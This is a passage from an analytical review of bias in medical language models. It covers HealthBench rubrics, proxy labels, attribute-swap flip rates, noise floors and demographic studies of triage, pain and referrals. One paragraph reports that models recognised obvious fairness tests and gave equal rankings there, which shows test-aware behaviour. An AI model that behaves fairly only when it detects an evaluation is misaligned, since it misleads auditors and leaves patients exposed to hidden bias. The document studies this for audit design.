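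*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) found US-specific assumptions in HealthBench rubrics when it tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 HealthBench questions about sexual and reproductive health, and its scores were consistently low. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended low-mercury fish that are common in India, such as rohu and katla, but the rubric called for a list based on the US market. Asked about the cost of an intrauterine device, it replied that government hospitals fit them free and gave a pharmacy price in rupees, but the rubric called for US insurance cover and a price in dollars.

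If a developer used these criteria as rewards, training would push the chatbot away from answers that suit its users. The study cannot show how common the problem is, because two of its authors found the examples by reading the answers. Some of the low scores also look at least partly deserved. In one case, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day, and the chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, along with seeing a doctor.

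*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such assumptions using two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench conversations. One was a plain machine translation. The other began as a draft that replaced foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines with Japanese ones, which physicians then checked and revised. An automated judge graded 18 models under both versions. On the criteria that differed between them, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same material again.

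This is the best evidence that a rubric can suit one population better than another, but it compares countries, whereas the 2019 study compared patients at a single hospital. The same criteria might also suit insured patients in cities better than uninsured patients in remote areas, but that is an inference.

Rubrics can also reward thoroughness that some patients do not want. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their Chinese cases, the answers met an average of only about 10 of the 30 criteria (34%). Eleven language models met between 40% and 52%, but an automated judge graded their answers, while other physicians graded the physicians' answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, the specialists' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically use 200 to 500.

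Dey and colleagues report that the women they work with, some of whom have limited literacy, prefer short next steps and warning signs to detailed guidelines. A chatbot may have good reason to give more information than a doctor who can see the patient again next week. But a reward for completeness would serve these women less well than it serves confident readers, though nobody has measured the difference.

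*GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a formal link to medical evidence, and it tries to improve on them by generating rubrics from clinical guidelines. This makes the criteria easier to justify, but guidelines vary by country. Hisada and colleagues, for example, had to replace American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones.

The other approach is to add criteria about equity. *WHBench* has one on patients' social circumstances and one on avoiding bias. Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians a bank of 73 general criteria, including whether an answer takes account of the patient's finances and access to medical facilities. Rewarding answers that do this could bring the target closer to need. Another criterion in the bank asks whether the system is equally accurate across languages and dialects, but a judge who sees one answer at a time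 cannot assess this, so a model could get full marks for fairness on every answer and still give some groups worse advice.

### Steering by benchmark scores

A benchmark can shape a model even if developers never train on it, because they tend to keep the versions that score well. OpenAI measures its progress with HealthBench and a successor, HealthBench Professional, which came out in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes 525 tasks based on physicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, with contributions from 190 physicians in 50 countries. To stop models from gaining points through length alone, the benchmark deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points.

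The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on OpenAI's new benchmark, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The article notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and ran its own models on it.

OpenMFM lists separate scores for consultations, documentation and medical research. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported HealthBench errors in difficult conversations, urgent situations and adjusting to the global health context. In urgent situations, the error rate was 0.4% for the thinking version of GPT-5 and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. These breakdowns show where a model has improved, but none is by patient group, so every result could improve even if a new version became much better for most people and slightly worse for one group.

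A breakdown by group would be hard to produce because many of the questions reveal little about the person asking. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified the 3,692 HealthBench conversations that came from consumers rather than professionals. Of these, 88% concerned an adult whose age group was not stated and only 1.9% concerned someone over 65, although some of the unspecified adults may also be over 65. The classification scheme has fields for age, language and region, but not for race.

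The overall score is an average over conversations, so a group's influence depends on its share of them:

change in overall score = sum over groups of (group's share × change in group's score)

If scores for the over-65s fell by 10 points and nothing else changed, the average across these conversations would fall by 0.019 × 10 = 0.19 points. A developer could easily miss this or put it down to chance. In the United States, adults over 65 visit doctors' offices more than three times as often as those aged 18 to 44.

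An average score can also hide faults in the criteria. In the Japanese comparison, the two versions of the rubrics ranked the 18 models similarly (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order), and the average score moved by less than 3 percentage points. A developer choosing between models would have noticed little difference, even though more than a sixth of the verdicts on the altered criteria had changed. The wrong verdicts would matter more if developers used the criteria as rewards in training, because each would push the model towards or away from a particular piece of advice.

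### Testing the comparison with spending

Recent papers on medical AI cite the 2019 study for different reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) mentions it as background to a test that adds a patient's race and sex to exam questions. Any stage of training could cause a changed answer in such a test. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou presents the algorithm as a failure of understanding and governance among the organisations that used it. *Rejected Dialects* comes closer to the cause by calling the reward a proxy, but it studies dialect rather than medicine.

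Proxy labels could cause equity failures in language models in the same way as in clinical risk algorithms. Training pushes a model towards a recorded target, and if that target differs from medical need by more for some groups than for others, the model's answers will serve those groups less well. Raters' choices and rubric points, which are used as targets for language models, clearly differ from need. There is good evidence that the size of the difference varies between countries, but much weaker evidence that it varies between speakers of different dialects.

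None of these studies tested whether the labels used to train a language model affect the medical advice it gives different patients. In 2019, researchers trained risk models that differed only in their labels and found that the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group changed. Yang did no training, while Dey and colleagues and Hisada and colleagues changed or examined how answers from already trained models were graded. In a comparable experiment, researchers would tune copies of one language model on different rewards, such as crowd workers' preferences and locally adapted rubrics, and compare the advice that different patients received.

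Even with that experiment, the two cases would differ, because a language model has no single label for an auditor to inspect and one training stage can undo or reverse the effect of another. Yang compared two reward models built on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The one built on the base version favoured standard English by 0.41 on average, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured the dialect by 0.19. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices, which leaves no separate scores to examine.

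What the model has to predict also depends on the user's question. The 2019 algorithm always estimated the same quantity, but users' questions to language models vary. In only about 11% of the consumer conversations in HealthBench do users ask whether or where to seek care, the decision most like choosing patients for a programme. Others ask about drug doses or diets, where an error need not involve underestimating how ill someone is. Sometimes the question itself is unclear. One HealthBench user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" Myna Bolo interpreted 48 as a number of hours, but in the rubric it was the user's age.

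Another difference is that a language model's training text contains criticism of biased medicine, probably including discussions of the 2019 study itself, while the insurance claims used to predict spending do not. This criticism could help a language model avoid some errors, especially if raters or rubrics reward it for doing so. But a model can still repeat a bias that it can describe. Yang cites earlier research which found that tuned models can show covert prejudice against African American Vernacular English without expressing any openly.

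Commercial developers disclose little about their training targets. OpenAI, for example, does not say what its "dedicated training" for health rewards. The company says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that work with more than 260 physicians shaped how urgently the model encourages people to follow up with a clinician, and that it built this approach "directly into the model". Executives told Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*, that physicians help train the health features as well as evaluate them. A spokesperson told Becker's, in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench.

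The same physicians' ideas of a good answer therefore probably influence both the training and the test. If so, the test could miss an assumption they share, just as an evaluation based on cost could not expose the fault in a cost label. But it is unclear from the statements whether rubric points serve as rewards, or how much they count relative to ordinary users' preferences. Outside researchers can compare the answers that different patients receive, but they cannot yet trace a difference back to the training target the way the 2019 team did.

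## Tests that change only the patient's identity

Auditors of medical language models rarely have the training label and patient records that the 2019 team worked with. Most of them use an attribute-swap test instead, which takes four steps:

1. Choose a medical case in which the patient's race or sex should not affect the right answer.
2. Make copies that differ only in the patient's stated race or sex, or in a name that suggests them.
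3. Send each copy to the model and pair up the answers.
4. Count the pairs in which the answer changed. Researchers call their share the flip rate.

The design comes from research on job discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers applications that were identical except for the name. Applications with names like Lakisha or Jamal got fewer callbacks than those with names like Emily or Greg.

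In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five language models on emergency triage. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from records of real visits to a Boston emergency department. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name, which was invented. The models then assigned each case one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index. GPT-4.1-Nano gave the two cases different levels in 9.9% of pairs, and Nemotron-3-Super did so in 43.8%.

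When Purkayastha and colleagues added a race and sex to exam questions, six models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of these changes may have had little to do with race or sex, because the software also added an age of 45 to questions that did not open with an age. This could put a 45-year-old at the start of a case about a newborn.

### The 2019 algorithm would have passed

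The 2019 algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race from Black to White would not have changed the score. The flip rate would have been zero, even though Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give a formula that helps to explain this. They write about men (m) and women (f), but the result holds for any two groups. For a person's record X, let T(X, m) be a version edited to look like a man's and T(X, f) a version edited to look like a woman's. The swap effect of a model h is the average difference between its predictions for the two versions:

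swap(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

Their Proposition 2 concerns a model trained on a flawed label Y + B, where Y is the quantity wanted and B is the label's error. The model sees only certain features of the record and predicts the average label among people with those features. The main assumption is that B may differ between the groups but, within each group, has no connection with anything else in the record. Both groups must also occur in the data, and the edited records must resemble records that could really occur. Then

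swap(model trained on Y + B) = swap(model trained on Y) + (E[B | m] − E[B | f]) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

where π(x) is the probability that a record with the features of x belongs to a man.

The proof is short. Among people with the same features, the average error is a mixture of the men's average and the women's average, weighted by the share who are men. The model's prediction is therefore

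prediction for x = E[Y | features of x] + E[B | f] + (E[B | m] − E[B | f]) × π(x)

Subtracting the prediction for the woman's version from the prediction for the man's version gives the proposition.

In the 2019 case, the groups are White and Black patients, and π(x) is the probability that the patient is White. The algorithm never received race, so swapping it leaves π unchanged and makes the last factor zero. A model trained on the right label would have a swap effect of zero for the same reason, so the difference in the label's error could be any size without producing a swap effect. The formula for a single prediction still contains π(x), so the model predicts lower spending for patients whose other data, such as past costs and procedures, resemble those of Black patients. The swap test misses this bias because the term containing π(x) is the same in both predictions and cancels when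 one is subtracted from the other.

The 2019 case does not meet the proposition's main assumption, because the shortfall in spending varied with patients' illnesses and the type of care. The formula would therefore misstate the size of the bias in the predictions. The identity test would still give zero, because changing something that is not an input to an algorithm cannot change its output.

The test can also flag an algorithm that serves patients better than one it passes. It would have flagged the family-history model that used race and passed the version without race, which underestimated Black participants' risk.

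A language model usually receives the patient's stated identity in the prompt, so changing that identity can reveal some bias. But the test holds the illness fixed, so it can miss a biased label's effect on how the model treats that illness. Suppose a model underrates the pain of sickle cell crises whatever race the prompt states. Changing the race would not change the model's answer, but Black patients would bear most of the harm because they have most of these crises in the United States. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a language model would pass the kind of audit that the 2019 algorithm failed.

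### Swap effects from correct labels

A swap effect does not prove that the label is biased, either. Isley and colleagues show this in Proposition 3, which covers a linear model fitted by least squares to the whole population. Let R be the model's features, s the average change in those features when the auditor swaps the identity, and α the model's weights. Then

swap effect = s · α, where α = Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y)

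The formula contains no label error. A swap effect can appear when the swap changes features that help predict the correct label Y, and identity can help predict Y when the record omits relevant information.

Suppose (with invented figures) that 40% of men and 20% of women smoke, and that a disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of everyone else. A developer trains a model on correct diagnoses, but the records do not mention smoking. The model will predict a risk of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11% for a man and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% for a woman. Swapping the patient's sex changes the prediction by three percentage points even though every label is correct. If the records included smoking, the difference would disappear.

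Isley and colleagues checked Proposition 2 on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then made biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's. Their models predicted these labels mainly from embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text). Swapping names, pronouns and similar cues moved the estimated probability that an applicant was a man by 91.2 percentage points. The formula predicts a swap effect of −0.67 + 2b × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in men's favour when b is 1. The measured effects matched the predictions almost perfectly.

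The swap effect with the original scores, −0.67, disadvantages men. It nearly vanished when the researchers gave the model fuller information about past academic performance, which suggests it came from missing features, as in the smoking example, and not from biased scoring.

The researchers also tried removing the gender cues, which guarantees a swap effect of zero. But when a second model was given one redacted application from a man and one from a woman, it could still tell which was which 81.2% of the time. Models trained on the redacted text could therefore still reproduce the biased labels, much as the 2019 algorithm did without using race. Replacing the embeddings with 396 criteria chosen with admissions staff worked better, with almost no swap effect and more women admitted. Isley and colleagues warn that biased labels can still distort how much weight each criterion gets.

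### Measuring the noise floor

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured noise floors with FairMedAgent, their software for testing clinical agents. These agents are language models that carry out a series of steps, in this case triage, ordering tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical wording, then compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no actions. Their main agent's actions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons (8.7%).

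The floor varied widely by action. It was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors. Most of the instability came from a minority of borderline decisions. For 75 of the main agent's 96 combinations of case and action, the decision was the same in all ten runs.

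Auditors can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer never changed an action, but a model hosted by an outside company still changed actions in 2.3% of comparisons. A test at zero also does not represent the answers patients will get if they use the model at a higher temperature. Checking that overall totals are stable, as Omar et al. did in a large audit of emergency cases, is not enough either, because many individual answers can flip while the totals stay the same.

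### Separating a flip rate from its floor

Suppose a model refers patients to a specialist 30% of the time when a case describes a woman and 40% of the time when it describes a man. An auditor runs 1,000 pairs. If the model answers each prompt independently, the expected results are:

| | Man referred | Man not referred |
|---|---|---|
| Woman referred | 120 | 180 |
| Woman not referred | 280 | 420 |

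The answer changes in 180 + 280 = 460 pairs, so the flip rate is 46%. If the auditor instead runs each prompt twice unchanged, two answers about the woman will differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two answers about the man 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The average floor is therefore 45%, so a gap of ten percentage points in referrals raises the flip rate by one point.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this holds for any yes-or-no action in a given case:

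expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (difference in probability)²

Here the expected flip rate is 0.45 + 0.10² = 0.46. With 1,000 pairs, chance can easily move the flip rate by a point or more, so the auditor would probably conclude that sex made no difference. An auditor who measured the floor only on the man's version would get 48%, which is above the flip rate.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 280 pairs only the man got a referral, and in 180 only the woman did. If sex had no effect, the two counts would be roughly equal, and chance would almost never produce a gap this large. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the two counts against each other, though effects that raise referrals for men in some cases and for women in others can still cancel out.

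*EQUITRIAGE* shows that a flip rate indicates little about direction. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest flip rate of the five models, but its changes put men at only a slight disadvantage. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version. For Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34, and its flip rate of 11.7% was far above its rerun floor of 0.4%.

DeepSeek-V3.1's triage levels were also close to calibrated by sex when Young and Matthews compared them with hospital admissions. This is almost the reverse of the 2019 algorithm, which would have passed a swap test but was badly calibrated for illness. The calibration is only partly reassuring, because doctors decide whom to admit. If they admit women too rarely, a model can match the admissions data and still underestimate women's need.

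### Rewording as a baseline

Rerunning the same prompt doesn't control for the effect of changing its wording. Turning "he" into "she" alters the text as well as the patient's sex, and language models can react to small changes of wording that have no medical meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change on 919 exam cases with the model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

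They then reanalysed a published test in which two Llama models answered questions about 100 patients, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Because larger edits change more answers, they matched each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. The edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only five of 120 comparisons. All five involved adding colourful language such as exclamations, and none involved gender. When edits were compared only with reruns of the same text, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effects of the paraphrases.

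The method can detect effects when they exist. When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender had a far larger effect than paraphrasing. In a separate test, models classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Changing the person to a woman cut the odds of "professor" by about 40% on average in the larger model. This clear bias almost never changed the final answer, because the model usually gave that answer a very high probability.

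The flip rates in these studies look similar, but most of them are not comparable:

| Source | What changed | Answer | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Nothing | Yes-or-no action | 2.5% to 23.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Wording of one sentence | Exam answer | 14.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Patient's gender | Exam answer | 14.9% |
| Purkayastha and colleagues | Race and sex added | Exam answer | 20.3% |
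| *EQUITRIAGE* | Patient's sex and first name | One of five triage levels | 9.9% to 43.8% |

Only the two rows from *Compared to What?* use the same model and cases. The other rows differ in both, and an answer can change in more ways on a five-level scale than on a yes-or-no question.

An identity effect no larger than a paraphrase effect could still matter. A patient's sex stays the same across consultations, so a small bias in one direction can add up, whereas a paraphrase may help one patient and harm the next. Paraphrases of medical cases can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline that an identity effect must exceed. A null result on this test is best read as a failure to distinguish the two effects.

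### A large null result on pain

Doctors in the United States have undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so a model that learned from their records might do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested for this in two studies. Both used four races and two sexes, and compared a White man with each of the other seven combinations. The prompt either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name.

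Study 1 gave six cases of acute pain to four models that can run on a hospital's own computers. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. The researchers removed the rating for the main test because a copied number could not reveal bias. No difference between patient identities in pain ratings or strong-opioid recommendations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Changing the patient's identity altered the opioid decision about as often as rerunning the same prompt.

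The opioid result is weak because it comes from only six cases. Study 1 could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups, which would be a large disparity in practice. The pain ratings were more precise, and every difference was within one point on a ten-point scale.

Study 2 added 50 cases written by a clinician and tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a total of 24 configurations (models with particular settings). None of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients when the prompt stated their race. Four were differences of 0.15 to 0.17 points in the pain rating. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on offered opioids about ten percentage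 points more often.

On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were again less certain, and nine of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid could have exceeded ten percentage points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could not have offered one much more often to any other patient. The clinician recommended a low dose of an opioid in every case, so the test could not show whether models withhold opioids fairly when an opioid is not appropriate.

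Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. One model recommended the high dose to the White man in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. Even the rates for two copies of Gemma 3 12B, running on different software and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's stated race would.

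This is good evidence against a large, direct effect of stated race or sex on pain ratings in these models. It does not settle whether the models rate pain correctly in illnesses that are more common in particular groups. The researchers also chose their hypotheses after seeing the results of Study 1, and every model had to give a short answer in a fixed format.

### Names, labels and dialect

An auditor also has to decide how to convey the patient's identity, and one result in the pain study shows that relying on a single name can mislead. Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. When Young and Matthews separated the two White men's names, the other groups averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh. They did not formally test this difference, but an audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against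 White men.

Different kinds of identity cue can produce results that conflict more seriously. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. The health prompts described symptoms and asked whether to seek care. They signalled that a user was Black or White with a first name, a stated racial label, an earlier conversation or, for Black users only, African American Vernacular English.

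The study covered nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight, the model appeared to favour Black users under at least one cue and White users under another, with a clear statistical difference between the two. Only one combination was an exception, so at least two of the three health combinations showed this pattern. An audit that used only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on which group the model favoured in 32.4% of cases.

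The way a prompt conveyed identity affected the answers more than the identity did. The correlation between responses to Black and White users was 0.98 when the cue was the same, compared with 0.66 between responses to the same group under different cues. One reason is that some cues barely convey race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts that stated their race, 9% to 36% of those that used a name and 9.7% of those written in dialect.

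A cue can also change a model's answers without conveying race. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet it had the largest differences between dialect and standard English of the three models. The wording of the question differed in the dialect prompts, so the model may have reacted to the grammar. The effect is real for someone who writes that way, whatever its cause, but an auditor would be wrong to call it a response to race.

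*EQUITRIAGE* found a similar problem with sex. When the researchers swapped both the patient's name and stated gender, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar bias, giving women less urgent triage levels more often than men. When they changed only the stated gender, the bias disappeared in Gemini-3-Flash but remained in DeepSeek-V3.1, at a ratio of 1.57.

### Ratings, decisions and rankings

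The form of answer requested can also affect whether a model favours or penalises a group. An earlier study of charitable aid found that language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants against each other. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, changing only the names on the applications and asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people.

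The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For triage, however, the ranking test could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.23 places or more. That is over three times the largest shift in the charity study, so the test could have missed a penalty of the size found there.

Patients listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An auditor who always listed the White patient first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

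The models also usually recognised the obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models always ranked the applicants equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked later what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by varying the applicants' qualifications, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness. A tie on identical cases is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real patients, whose cases are never identical.

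Nearly all of these results come from answers that are easy to count, such as a number, a triage level or a choice from a list. The pain study asked for a one-sentence explanation with each answer, but the researchers did not analyse these explanations. Long-form answers could give two patients the same recommendation but with different warnings or urgency, which a flip rate would not detect.

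## Do the errors run in the predicted direction?

The 2019 case supports a prediction about language models. If a group has received less care than it needed, a model trained on records of that care should rate the group's members as needing less care than equally ill people from other groups. It might forecast lower spending for Black patients than for White patients with the same illness, or suggest fewer tests for people without insurance. Attribute-swap tests can check this if researchers report which way the answers changed as well as how often.

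Black patients in the 2019 study had lower costs than White patients only when the two groups were equally ill, meaning they had the same number of conditions. A model that reproduces spending patterns could therefore respond to a patient's race in either direction, depending on how much of the illness the case describes.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that hospitals spend $5,000 a year per condition on White patients and $4,000 on Black patients. A case mentions two conditions, but similar patients have an average of 0.5 unmentioned conditions if they are White and 1.5 if they are Black. A perfect predictor of spending would give $12,500 for the White patient (2.5 × $5,000) and $14,000 for the Black patient (3.5 × $4,000). If the case mentioned all four of a patient's conditions, the predictions would be $20,000 for a White patient and $16,000 for a Black patient. A higher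 prediction for the Black patient in a case with few details is therefore compatible with a biased label, so detailed cases give a fairer test.

### Forecasts of cost, length of stay and survival

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the model outputs most similar to the 2019 label in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*. They took 200 patients from published case reports, removed any mention of race and made four versions of each: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote a full medical report on each version, ending with the expected cost for someone without insurance and the expected number of days in hospital. They collected ten reports per version to allow for random variation.

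GPT-3.5 projected a higher cost for the White patient in 59% of comparisons with the Black patient, and a longer stay in 58.5%. It also projected higher costs and longer stays more often for White patients than for Asian or Hispanic patients. These results are shares of comparisons, so they do not show how many dollars or days separated the groups. If each of the 200 patients counts as one comparison, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 59 to 41 only about 1% of the time.

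The evidence on GPT-4 is weaker. The paper's abstract says both models show both patterns, but its results describe GPT-4 as more balanced on cost and report a similar trend only for length of stay. GPT-4 also gave no definite cost in 29% of its reports, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5.

The lower figures for Black patients may be accurate forecasts of spending, since hospitals in the 2019 study did spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The figures become errors only when someone uses them to measure need.

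In a second test, Yang, Liu and colleagues asked the models whether each of 200 patients, all of whom had died after treatment, had lived or died. GPT-3.5 predicted death for 61.3% of the Black versions and 56.9% of the White versions. It also tended to give Black patients more severe diagnoses in cases other than cancer. It thus projected lower spending but worse health for Black patients, which resembles what the 2019 audit found in real records. But each percentage has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 4.4-point gap in predicted deaths could be due to chance.

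Both models date from 2023, and more recent evidence on forecasts concerns prognosis, not spending. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. On a five-point scale, Claude rated the outlook 0.055 points worse when the patient was described as Black rather than White, and 0.029 points better when the patient was described as Asian rather than White. The other two models showed no statistically significant racial difference. Claude's forecast for Black patients moved in the same direction as GPT-3.5's survival forecast, but the difference was small.

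### Recommendations for care

The largest test of recommendations gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York medical school where the researchers work. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. This fits the prediction, because poorer patients have long had less access to such tests.

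Most of the other results contradict the prediction. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for other patients with identical symptoms.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases to compare each of 23 patient groups with a version that stated no background. Across the nine models, being Black, unhoused, Indigenous or transgender raised the chance of an "urgent" label by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, or 15 to 18 extra urgent labels per 1,000 patients. Effects this small call for caution because the study made 92 comparisons (23 groups on four questions) and describes no correction for their number, so four or five would probably reach the usual significance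 threshold by chance. It also did not measure how much answers varied between reruns.

The effects on mental health referrals are much too large to dismiss in this way. Describing a patient as gay, bisexual, transgender or unhoused raised the rate of recommended mental health assessments by 2.5 to 32 percentage points. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended no mental health assessment when the case omitted the patient's background, but recommended one when it gave a sexual orientation or a transgender or non-binary identity. Two physicians saw no clinical reason for the assessment.

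Stating that the patient was heterosexual had the same effect in that case. The models may have been responding partly to the mention of sexuality itself, since a note about back pain would not usually include it unless it mattered. When the researchers challenged GPT-4o about 40 of its recommendations, it withdrew 24, and its explanations often cited the greater vulnerability of marginalised groups to mental illness. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its answer, but these explanations are consistent with a model that has learned about health disparities and applies that information where it is irrelevant.

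*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 100 gastroenterology cases. Across ten models, the odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for a Black unhoused patient as for a patient with no stated background, and 1.49 times as high for a low-income patient. If models recommended the assessment for 20% of patients with no stated background, odds 1.63 times as high would correspond to about 29%. The two studies share several researchers and much of their design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

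It is hard to say whether a mental health referral reflects a higher or lower estimate of a patient's need. The referral offers an extra service that would benefit some patients, but a doctor who sees the suggestion might conclude that a stomach complaint is psychological and order fewer tests. An increase in these referrals is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction.

### Why over-triage can also harm

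In the emergency department example from the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quickly assessing someone who turned out to be fine did limited harm. A model can do more harm by recommending an invasive procedure, which carries its own risks, or an admission that an uninsured patient may have to pay for. Omar and colleagues also warn that unnecessary mental health referrals could stigmatise people and deepen their distrust of doctors.

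A misplaced referral can distract from an emergency. In another of their cases, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure had severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. At least five models added a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, unhoused or gay. The patient would still need urgent treatment, but the extra recommendation could suggest that anxiety caused the pain.

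If a model over-triages unhoused patients by moving them up one level without a medical reason, other patients with the same symptoms wait longer. Those made to wait could include poor patients who are not labelled as unhoused, even though the model appears to favour disadvantaged people.

### Referrals in China and dental treatment

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 cases. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients. The gaps were much smaller for low-income patients (0.8 points) and ethnic minorities (1.1 points). Qwen accounted for most of the insurance gap.

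Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as refusals, because hospitals in China have a financial reason to turn away people who may not be able to pay. A referral can also give a patient access to better care. If the referrals are refusals, the result closely fits the prediction, because the advice reflects what hospitals do rather than what patients need. But the study did not establish why the models made the referrals. It also found no difference by income or insurance in recommendations for advanced imaging, although Omar and colleagues had found one.

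In the same study, the models gave higher agreement ratings to statements in favour of treating men's pain than to statements in favour of treating women's. In one case the average ratings were 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women on a five-point scale. This also fits the prediction if doctors have tended to undertreat women's pain, though the gap is small.

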